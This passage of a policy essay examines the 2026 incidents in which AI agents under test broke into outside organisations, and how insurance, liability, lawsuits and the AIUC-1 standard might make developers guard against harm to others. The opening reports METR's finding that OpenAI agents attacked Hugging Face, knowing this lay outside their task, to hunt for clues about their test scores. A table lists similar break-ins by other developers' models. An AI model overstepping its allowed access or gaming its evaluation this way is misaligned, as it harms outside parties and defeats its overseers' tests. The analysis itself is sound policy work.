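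About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. METR thinks they were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. The attack was probably unnecessary, because they had already worked out the hidden data. But they wrongly believed that an automated judge would check how they had obtained it.

METR acknowledges some weaknesses in its account. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material. The researchers also worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

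This incident tests Kvist's worry about trust fairly well, because there was no criminal to blame, only the AI and its developer. In experiments, people generalised most readily from AI that misbehaved by itself. The incident is a poor test of what a certificate can do, because it involved no product, only an internal test for which OpenAI had weakened the guardrails. OpenAI says in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe.

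### What other developers disclosed

OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. Over the next two months, three rivals revealed that their own models had hacked outside organisations. The dates in this table come from *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026).

| Made public | Developer | What its AI did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Broke into three organisations during tests |
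| 5 August | Meta | Reached the internet during a test and hacked a company |
| 18 September | Google | Hacked three companies during a test in May |
| 24 September | OpenAI | Got into an Australian government portal in June |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Used American government websites in unexpected ways |

Some of these cases had a common cause. The start-up Irregular ran the tests for both Google and Meta, and its spokesperson said that Meta's episode involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. As with the lead paint on Chinese toys, anyone who heard about one company had good reason to suspect the others.

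The incidents involving government websites were less serious than the reports suggest. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a portal for Medicare statistics. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Albanese also complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose the incident.

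In the United States, OpenAI's agents had read public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and OpenAI found no sign of a break-in. But the research lab Transluce found that agents, apparently from OpenAI, had tried and failed to attack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. In October Ortutay also reported some crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to attack Canada's national archives. Transluce doesn't confidently attribute those attempts to OpenAI.

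### Users and buyers

OpenAI did not lose users en masse after it admitted to the break-in. Ten weeks later, at its developer conference on 29 September 2026, it said it had 1.2 billion weekly users. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million.

Growth could still have paused. If it had stopped completely on 21 July, the number of users would have had to rise by half in about nine and a half months to reach 1.2 billion, which is quick but not impossible for a company growing this fast.

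About a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing companies, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Use at work is rising gradually. But a count of companies could miss the hesitation that AIUC hopes to reduce. A bank that postpones its customer service agent because of news of AI incidents still counts as a user if its programmers use an AI coding tool.

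Buyers seem to want more assurance, but there is no sign that the July incident is the reason. AIUC's funding and its partnership with the American accountants' body were announced in the autumn, but both deals probably took months to arrange, and buyers were already asking AIUC for reassurance in 2025.

### Investors and insurers

An event study like the one on chemical accidents would be difficult here. Hugging Face reported an intrusion about a week before OpenAI took responsibility, so the news came out in stages. Large technology companies also usually publish quarterly results in late July, which moves their share prices too. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so even a sharp drop in the value of their AI models might barely affect their share prices. Investors had not abandoned AI by mid-November, when Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze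 new models*, described an industry that was generating both stock market gains and deep fears.

The clearest interruption came from OpenAI itself. The day after its disclosure about American government websites, it paused the training of its most advanced models. Two days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns about the model's unauthorised behaviour. The delay was short enough that outside testers were reporting on the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, before the end of the year.

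Insurers have responded to AI incidents by reconsidering cyber cover for all their customers, which affects the whole industry. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the companies reviewing the wording of their policies. A traditional policy covers damage done by an attacker, but it isn't clear whether an AI agent acting by itself counts as one, or who should pay for what it does. None of the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed by then had caused any reported damage, and insurers were not known to have paid any claims for them.

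But this had begun before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. A day earlier, Rosanes (2026) warned in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that ordinary policies were never designed for AI agents.

Some insurers are also excluding AI from other kinds of policy. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described growing interest in such exclusions. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that insurers are removing AI cover faster than they are adding it, and that many companies have lost cover without knowing it. Her company sells insurers evidence about AI risk, so she benefits if they think they need more of it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes over what the new exclusions mean.

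An exclusion raises the cost of using AI, whether the developer is careful or careless. Suppose the bank's agent saves it $400,000 a year, and a separate AI policy costs $60,000. The bank will buy the policy and keep the agent. A small credit union whose agent saves only $40,000 might give it up or keep it without cover. An insurer could instead exclude only agents that have no certificate, which would reward careful developers. AIUC has an interest in insurers doing this.

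### Public trust

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* provides the best American survey series on attitudes to AI. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
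| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The only large change in opinion came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became famous, and no single accident explains it. Opinion has barely moved since then. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, so the rise from 50 to 52 per cent in the last year could easily be chance.

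Pew carried out the 2026 survey from 22 to 28 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so it is a good baseline, but there is no later survey to compare it with. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, October 2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants, but YouGov asked a different question in a different country. *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Euronews, August 2026) reported that people trusted AI companies even less than AI itself, but that survey was published a month after the attack and may have been done before it.

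Pew has asked its question in June or August in each of the past three years. If it does so again in 2027, it could easily detect a drop as large as the 23-point fall in support for nuclear energy around the time of Three Mile Island, but it could not distinguish a two-point drop from chance.

AI companies might not lose many customers even after a large loss of trust. The share of Americans who are more excited than concerned about AI halved between 2021 and 2026, yet ChatGPT, which didn't exist in 2021, had over a billion weekly users soon after that period. People seem able to worry about AI and still use it every day. If distrust harms the industry, it is more likely to do so through voters, as Kvist fears, than through lost sales.

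### Lawsuits after the break-in

State attorneys general reacted within weeks. The Iowa Attorney General led a coalition that demanded answers from OpenAI. The coalition included 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama subpoenaed the company on 24 August.

Some of their statements are imprecise. The Pennsylvania Attorney General wrote that OpenAI had "released" the model, when the company was still testing it internally. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls the incident a "massive" data breach, though METR found that the agents were mainly looking for clues to their test scores. Voters will probably remember something closer to the press releases than to METR's report.

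California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of being a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably harms the public. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta says the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security.

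The suit names only OpenAI, and California has a particular reason to hold it to its promises. Attorney General Rob Bonta approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under an agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting. Bonta also said he was watching whether the rest of the industry obeyed state law.

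Public nuisance claims can spread from one company to its competitors. Local governments in California brought them against several makers of lead paint, and three of the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. If Bonta wins, another state could try the same argument against any developer whose agents have broken into someone else's network.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This may be true and may help OpenAI in court, but it also gives others a reason to blame the whole industry.

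Four days before California filed its suit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. They asked a court in San Francisco to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models. Swenson reports that the nonprofits cite documented cyberattacks and the companies' own statements that AI might someday destroy humanity. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) also lists bioweapons as a reason.

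If the plaintiffs won, the effect on the industry would be greater than anything that happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island. But filing a suit costs little, and a request to freeze an entire industry is unlikely to succeed. The suit also mostly targets companies that had incidents of their own. Four of the five defendants had disclosed break-ins by their models, and only SpaceXSI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, had no such incident in Ortutay's timeline.

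Other suits have nothing to do with Hugging Face. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice. Florida announced the first of these suits in June, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Attributing all the lawsuits of late 2026 to the July incident would exaggerate its effect.

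Congress had passed no general AI safety law by mid-November. Democrats had just won control of Congress and were stressing the need for regulation, so it may pass such a law in 2027.

### How rivals responded

Companies that had no part in the break-in expected it to lead to rules on them too. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that many of them signed a letter on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement, urging the American government not to ban models that anyone can download. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed, OpenAI and Google joined later, and Anthropic did not sign. The following Monday, Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed an alliance to build open tools for defending networks.

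The companies were defending downloadable models, but the OpenAI models that carried out the attack were not downloadable. The companies still had some reason for concern, because people who worry about AI safety saw the break-in as a preview of what downloadable models might do once they caught up. A spillover can evidently affect the part of an industry that people expect to be most dangerous next, even if a different part failed.

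### The Cruise accident

An accident with one company's driverless taxi shows how a competitor can escape the consequences. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

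California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped running its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024.

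Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept its permits. Its ridership grew from about 10,000 rides a week in August 2023 to 100,000 a week in August 2024, and it raised $5.6 billion from investors in October 2024. In February 2024, however, a crowd in San Francisco set one of its cars on fire, and a state regulator suspended its application to expand before approving it within weeks.

California did pass a law for the whole industry in 2024, which lets police report driverless cars for breaking traffic rules. But San Francisco officials were complaining even before the accident that driverless cars blocked streets and fire engines, so the law can't be attributed to Cruise alone.

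Waymo had two advantages. Cruise's dishonesty was part of what ruined it, and that dishonesty was not evidence about Waymo's cars. Each company also needed its own permit, so the state could stop Cruise and let Waymo keep running, much as the aviation authority grounded the DC-10 while other planes kept flying. No such permit exists for the bank's agent.

### Grok and rules for every chatbot

Britain's response to Grok was the opposite. Grok is a chatbot that xAI, now part of SpaceX, built into the social network X. Around the start of January 2026, users found that it would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to undress them, and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

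Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation into X. Those measures affected one company, but in February the British government announced that it would extend duties on illegal content to the providers of all AI chatbots, including some that the Online Safety Act had not covered. A company whose chatbot can't produce pictures could have to comply with new rules because Grok was used to make fake pictures of people undressed.

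The scandal sped up changes that were partly under way. Parliament had already passed a law making it a crime to create intimate images without consent, and ministers now hurried it into force. In December, the government had also announced plans to ban "nudification" tools.

The Grok case also weakens the argument that misuse does the industry less damage because the public can blame the user. Thousands of people deliberately misused Grok, yet governments acted against the company and then wrote rules for its competitors. The victims could see which product had made the pictures and that it had done so on request. A hospital hit by a cyberattack may never learn which model helped the attacker, but if it does, the reaction could be just as broad.

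### What else was happening in 2026

During the same months, the heads of AI companies were warning about their own technology, and several, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, supported slowing its development. A voter who became more worried in September might have been reacting to the Australian portal incident, to Amodei, or to both. The two are also connected, since each new incident makes the warnings more convincing.

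Jobs are another source of worry. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of adults under 30 said they were more concerned than excited about AI, the first time a majority had said so. Pew links their wariness to fears about work. That survey also came before the break-in, so it can't have been a reaction to it.

Rapid gains in capability make AI more frightening but also bring in customers, because a model that can break into a well-run company is also good at writing software. The number of users might therefore have kept rising even if the incidents put many people off. Measuring the loss would require knowing how many people would have used AI if the agents had stayed in their test.

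The closest thing to such a comparison is the eight weeks between 21 July and 18 September, when the public knew that OpenAI's agents had hacked a company but didn't yet know about Google's. If people were leaving because of the break-in itself, ChatGPT should have grown more slowly than Google's Gemini during that time. If they had turned against AI in general, both should have slowed. OpenAI and Google announce their user totals only occasionally, so for now only they could check.

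## Can a voluntary standard make companies guard against harm that falls on others?

A voluntary standard can make a company protect outsiders if buyers insist on the certificate and the standard requires an effective safeguard. Buyers may come to insist on AIUC-1, but its requirement on cyber misuse is too weak. Courts and insurers could add pressure, but only where victims can hold the developer liable, which is hard after a cyberattack. The most successful industry scheme of this kind, in American nuclear power, had the backing of a government regulator.

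### Why a company may decline a worthwhile safeguard

As an example with invented figures, suppose the developer of a coding agent is considering a safeguard that would cost $1 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a serious attack using the agent by one percentage point.

| | Loss if the attack happens | Value of the safeguard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $40 million | $0.4 million |
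| Everyone else | $400 million | $4 million |
| Total | $440 million | $4.4 million |

The safeguard would cost the developer $1 million and gain it $0.4 million, so the developer declines to buy it, although it is worth $4.4 million to everyone together. Even careful managers could decide this, because buying the safeguard would raise their costs above their competitors' and bring the company little benefit.

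The developer would change its mind if the safeguard were worth another $0.6 million a year to it. A lower insurance premium or a contract that depended on the safeguard could provide this. A court could do the same by making the developer pay at least $60 million, or 15 per cent of other people's losses.

Some of the $400 million may fall on rival developers, who share a reputation with this one. If a scandal would cost ten rivals $10 million each, the safeguard is worth $0.1 million a year to each and $1 million to all ten. Together they could pay the missing $0.6 million, but each would prefer that the other nine pay.

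The safeguard is worth less if attackers can switch to another product. If nine in ten attacks would happen anyway with another tool, the safeguard's value to everyone else falls to about $0.4 million, and its total value of $0.8 million no longer covers its cost. It could become worthwhile again if the other products had it too, since attackers would have fewer places to go. This is a good reason to want a standard that many developers follow.

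### What buyers can enforce

Banks could close the gap even if they don't care about it. If they buy only from certified developers, and their contracts bring this developer $2 million a year in profit, it will pay $1 million for a safeguard that the certificate requires. Kvist relies on this mechanism, which needs no court or insurer and works before anything has gone wrong.

But the developer will buy only what the standard requires, such as a $50,000 filter if that is enough for F001, AIUC-1's requirement on cyber misuse. The bank has no reason to ask for more, because it isn't the one at risk. A rival certifier could leave out the society domain and charge less, and a bank that worries about data leaks would find that certificate just as useful.

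AIUC's historical examples mostly avoid the problem of harm that falls only on others. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) describes Franklin's fire insurance company and Underwriters' Laboratories, which insurers funded to test electrical products. A fire could spread to the neighbours, but it usually burned the owner's house first, so the owner also had reasons to be careful. By contrast, a bank might never find out that its supplier's coding agent had helped someone attack a hospital.

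They also say that the car insurers' safety institute, founded in 1959, contributed to a 90 per cent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. The institute rated cars for crashworthiness and lobbied for airbags. But American deaths per mile had already fallen by more than three-quarters between 1921 and 1960, when the institute had barely started.

### What a court would count as reasonable care

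If the hospital sued the developer for negligence, it would have to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. American courts can treat a voluntary standard as evidence of what such care involves. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards therefore already have some legal force. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still blamed the owner, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

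Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that decision, later expressed the idea as a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. In the example, a $1 million safeguard would prevent $4 million of expected harm to others, so the developer should have bought it.

Trout (2025) writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that in practice, courts mostly compare a company with the best practice in its industry. A strict standard could therefore help the hospital even if the developer had never applied for a certificate, because the hospital's lawyer could ask why the developer lacked a safeguard that its competitors had.

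A weak standard could do the opposite, because a developer with the $50,000 filter could show the court its AIUC-1 certificate as proof that it had been careful. The hospital could cite the tugboat case in reply, since following industry custom is not a complete defence. But it would still have to prove that a better safeguard was available and would have stopped the attack. Before any of this, it would have to identify the product the attackers used.

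### Insurance works only where there is liability

Insurance can make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. In research he did before joining AIUC and without its funding, Cristian Trout asks when insurers more than offset this by inspecting clients, setting conditions and charging careless clients more. He cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer drivers, and monitoring made them 30 per cent safer still.

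Suppose an insurer has agreed to pay whatever the developer owes to others. If the developer is liable for the full $400 million, the safeguard saves the insurer $4 million a year in expected claims. The insurer could offer a $2 million discount to a developer that adopts the safeguard, and both would gain. But if no court would make the developer pay the hospital, the insurer expects no claim and has no reason to offer a discount.

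Criminals can't buy insurance against liability for their crimes, and a court may decide that they alone are to blame for an attack. Trout accepts that insurance can reduce accidents but not deliberate attacks, and writes that "insurers will never replace the police". But an AI developer might be liable for carelessly making a crime easier. Kierans and colleagues point out that the operator of a nuclear plant remains liable for harm that other people cause if the plant's security was inadequate, and they think the same should apply to AI companies.

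Liability also has little effect on a company that couldn't pay the damages. If the developer is worth only $50 million, it can lose no more than that, so the safeguard is worth at most $0.5 million to it, however strict the law is. It also has no reason to buy $400 million of insurance, because most of the money would protect victims rather than the company. A law requiring insurance could solve this, and Trout cites evidence from environmental damage that such laws can work.

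Trout (2024) treated AI developers' inability to pay damages as the main problem. A year later, somewhat to his surprise, Trout concluded that it wasn't. The largest technology companies could pay damages of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurance could cover, though many start-ups could not. He now gives more weight to competition for customers, the industry's shared reputation and the overconfidence of founders.

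Trout thinks insurers can improve safety most where rare disasters harm people who aren't customers. Customers already punish a product that often causes them small losses, so insurers have less to add there. By this reasoning, insurance could be most useful against societal harm, but the AI policies on sale when he wrote covered small and medium losses from products, much like the ElevenLabs policy that AIUC later issued.

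He also finds that insurers put more effort into large policies, and people in the industry told him that those above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Most start-ups that want an AIUC-1 certificate would need much smaller policies. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which belong to the companies they insure, do best.

Clear liability matters too, because insurers can save money either by preventing harm or by helping clients avoid blame for it. Trout cites research showing that some cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information, a practice that would make clients harder to sue without making anyone safer.

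### Losses that strike many policyholders at once

Even a liable company may be unable to buy insurance if the same fault could affect many companies at once. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year, has expected claims of $10 million whether the losses are independent or all happen together. But if they all happen together, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $1 billion.

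| | Independent losses | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Worst case to prepare for | About $20 million | $1 billion |
| Cost of keeping that money ready, at 5% | $1 million | $50 million |
| Premium per client, before other costs | $11,000 | $60,000 |

If losses are independent, the insurer's claims would exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If they come from a shared fault, the insurer usually pays nothing but has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $1 billion. It has to keep that money available, so it charges over five times as much or refuses to sell the policy.

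AI products carry this risk because many of them use the same few models. AIUC has advised financial regulators to track how many institutions depend on a common model or agent platform. Tracking this would show insurers where losses might accumulate, though it wouldn't reduce them.

Insurers already avoided most of the largest losses before they began to exclude AI. Trout writes that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and that they cap the payout on any one claim. A large cyberattack on a power grid could be excluded both as a war-like act and as a failure of critical infrastructure. He also notes that Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, prepared exclusions for generative AI in late 2025.

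Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, sees an opportunity for specialist insurers to sell the cover that ordinary policies have dropped. These insurers could also require buyers to hold a certificate, which would give AIUC-1 more influence. The new policies would help the bank recover its losses when its agent makes a costly mistake, but they would help the hospital only if they covered attacks on strangers.

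Trout and colleagues concede that insurers can't encourage good behaviour effectively when they can't model a technology's risks. Models of cyberattack risk are still poor, and an insurer would struggle to set a premium from estimates as uncertain as SaferAI's.

### The Price-Anderson Act and the bill for Three Mile Island

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when insurers didn't want to cover nuclear reactors and utilities were reluctant to build them without insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators insure against claims from the public and limited how much they would owe after an accident. Trout says the government had to push insurers into offering this cover, but that the insurers then made a serious effort to model the risk.

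The scheme now has two layers. Each large reactor carries $500 million of private insurance, according to the American Nuclear Society. If claims exceed that, the operators of every large reactor pay into a common fund, which could cost them roughly $165 million for each reactor they own, wherever the accident happened. Together, the two layers provide about $16.1 billion per incident.

This gives every operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety, which is what Kvist wants from AI companies. But Trout points out that operators pay into the second layer only after an accident. That layer had existed since 1975, but operators didn't start supervising each other until after Three Mile Island, when they had seen a disaster and started to pay some premiums in advance.

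The limit on liability also has a drawback. As Kierans and colleagues observe, it caps what victims can claim, however large the damage is. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated compensation for the Fukushima accident at 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion. After an American accident of that size, Congress would have to decide who paid the amount above the limit.

AIUC claimed in an essay that private insurance fully paid for the clean-up of Three Mile Island. This is wrong, and AIUC may have confused insurance for the public's claims with insurance on the plant. Insurers paid the public's claims, which came to about $71 million including legal costs, according to the NRC, the nuclear regulator. But decontaminating the reactor cost about $1 billion, and the owner had only $300 million of insurance on the plant.

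GAO's *The Cleanup Effort at Three Mile Island*, a January 1982 report by Congress's auditors, shows that the plant's owner needed another $656 million for the clean-up and had no money of its own for the work apart from the insurance. Pennsylvania's governor proposed sharing the bill among the utility industry, the federal government, two states, the owner and its customers. The federal government had committed $123 million to research at the site, which GAO thought could cut the clean-up cost by up to $54 million.

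Public money still mattered nearly four years later. In *Research and Development Related to Three Mile Island Unit 2 (TMI-2)*, Denton (1985) warned NRC colleagues that the White House budget office had cut $20 million in funding for this research while the NRC was working out how such cuts might delay the clean-up.

Insurance therefore covered less than a third of the cost, and electricity customers and taxpayers helped to pay the rest. Insurers and utilities had not solved this problem by themselves. After the accident, the NRC feared that owners might be unable to pay for a clean-up, so it began requiring them to carry insurance, which must now be at least $1.06 billion for each site.

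### How chemical and nuclear companies policed themselves

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, shows the risk of a standard without enforcement. In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) followed 3,606 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and found that members reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than similar companies that hadn't joined. The programme expelled nobody for breaking its rules during those years, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing very little.

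Later research found the same weakness for pollution but not for accidents. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside it. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, by the same researchers and also from 2013, estimated that joining cut accidents by about 69 per cent.

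Companies seem to have worked hard on the harm they would partly suffer themselves. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and frightens its neighbours, while routine pollution mostly harms strangers who may never find out where it came from. Cyber misuse will often resemble pollution in this respect, unless investigators get better at identifying the AI product behind an attack.

Nuclear utilities had better results with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the inspection body they set up after Three Mile Island. INPO grades plants and recommends improvements. Trout explains that INPO relies mostly on peer pressure but also affects what operators pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, sells policies only to INPO members and uses the inspections to help set premiums.

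| | Responsible Care in its first years | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Chemical companies in the main trade association | Every American nuclear utility |
| Who checked | The companies themselves | INPO's inspectors |
| Cost of doing badly | Very little | A bad grade, a higher premium, trouble with the regulator |
| Later record | Slower cuts in emissions than at non-members, but fewer accidents | Fewer emergency shutdowns and higher output |

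Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by 2000. Over the same period, the reactors' electricity output rose from about 56 per cent of the theoretical maximum to about 88 per cent. Frequent emergency shutdowns are a bad sign, though a reactor that runs steadily isn't necessarily safe.

INPO doesn't account for all of the improvement. Every utility joined, so members can't be compared with non-members, and the regulator also tightened its rules after 1979. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) attributes a rise of about 10 per cent in output to market reforms and changes of ownership. The scheme has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid.

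INPO's influence depended on the regulator, the NRC. Drawing on a history by Joseph Rees, Trout describes how INPO leaked damaging information about a plant's owner to the NRC, which led to the dismissal of the owner's chief executive. The NRC could revoke the owner's licence, so the threat was serious. AIUC can withdraw a certificate, but the developer can still sell to anyone who doesn't ask for one.

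Peer pressure can also keep problems hidden. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that the two sides settled abruptly because other plant owners wanted to avoid more bad publicity. AI developers who worry about a shared reputation might also prefer to keep an incident private, even when publishing the cause would help others protect themselves.

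In 1979 most nuclear utilities were regional monopolies, so one could lend engineers to another without losing customers. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same buyers, and an agreement to delay a product for safety reasons might break competition law. Trout thinks their industry safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO.

### Conflicts of interest at AIUC

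AIUC writes the standard, tests products, issues certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. The nuclear industry divided these jobs among several organisations. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that combining them creates a conflict of interest at every step.

The developer also has a good deal of control. It chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors compete for repeat business and may be tempted to be lenient. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the rated companies paid the agencies and many ratings were too high. AIUC-1 also doesn't define an AI agent, so the developer decides which of its products count as agents and what the audit covers.

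AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC would bear the losses on agents it certifies. This answer is reasonable for some harms. Suppose AIUC earns $100,000 from certifying a doubtful agent and sells its developer a $2 million policy. If the agent's faults add 3 percentage points to the chance of a full claim, they cost AIUC an expected $60,000 a year, and it still gains by passing the agent. If they add 10 points, the expected cost is $200,000, and AIUC should fail the agent.

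The reply depends on how much of the risk AIUC keeps, since insurance businesses often pass most of their losses to other insurers. The reply also applies only to losses that AIUC insures. If the policy pays only for data leaks and invented facts, AIUC pays no claims when an agent helps criminals attack a hospital, and loses at most some of its reputation. The counter-incentive is therefore weakest in the society domain, where Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy the requirements.

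Trout also argues that an insurer that dominates its market may prefer to keep the industry's standard low. Courts judge negligence partly by the industry's usual practice, so stricter practice can make the insurer's clients liable for more. Trout doesn't apply this argument to his employer, AIUC. AIUC doesn't dominate the market, but it insures companies and writes a standard that courts could use to judge them.

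AIUC could reduce these conflicts by letting another organisation decide what the society domain requires and who has met it. AIUC has advised financial regulators that the people who review an AI system should be independent of those who develop it. It could apply the same principle to its own certificates by separating the people who grant them from the people who sell insurance. AIUC leaves the buyer to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That works when a bank accepts a risk to its own money, but the bank can't sensibly accept a risk on behalf of a hospital it has never dealt with.

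### Leaving harm to the public to the law

Legislators could avoid most of these problems by making developers liable for harm to strangers. Such a law would not have to require any particular safeguard. If the developer in the example had to pay more than 15 per cent of other people's losses, and could afford to, it would buy the safeguard out of self-interest.

The lawsuits of late 2026, such as California's against OpenAI, might change the law without a new statute. But a lawsuit comes after the damage and may take years. The break-in at Hugging Face was also unusual because OpenAI admitted that its own agents were responsible, and criminals who use a coding agent are unlikely to admit what they did.

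Several proposals would combine a legal duty with private checks. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Someone other than AIUC would then decide whether AIUC was fit to certify. CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a federal scheme, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, for losses that hit too many companies at once for private insurers to cover.

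Trout wants to make insurance compulsory, but only for the few developers with the most advanced models and only for specified catastrophes. Each developer would need cover of at least $2 billion. It couldn't buy this from a captive, an insurer it owns, because the risk would stay with the company. He hopes developers would form a mutual, as nuclear operators did. If they refused, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly.

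Trout contrasts this plan with a law that would make thousands of companies buy $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accidents. Insurers would then have many small clients and little reason to study any of them closely. The narrower plan would be expensive. Insurers told him that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured each year, and at that rate $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. The largest developers could pay this, but it would ruin a start-up that builds customer service agents.

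Nobody can yet say what a fair premium would be. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the American government borrow an exercise from its terrorism insurance programme. Officials describe an imaginary disaster, such as a cyberattack that disables several cloud-computing companies, and ask insurers to estimate their losses. The exercise would show who would have to pay and who has no cover, but not how likely the disaster is.

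The main argument against relying on law alone is that law changes slowly. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, while a legislature would probably revise an AI law every few years at best. A rule that named particular tests could be out of date before it took effect. Governments also have fewer specialists than the companies they would regulate. Trout worries, though, that a private system that seems to work could discourage governments from hiring their own experts.

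Combining law with voluntary standards would use the strengths of each. The law could require developers to take care not to harm strangers, set how much they must pay if they fail, and specify who must carry insurance. Voluntary standards could set out which tests show that a developer has been careful, and those tests could change as models improve. Lawmakers could make a voluntary requirement compulsory once it had proved effective, as happened with airbags after car insurers lobbied the government to require them.

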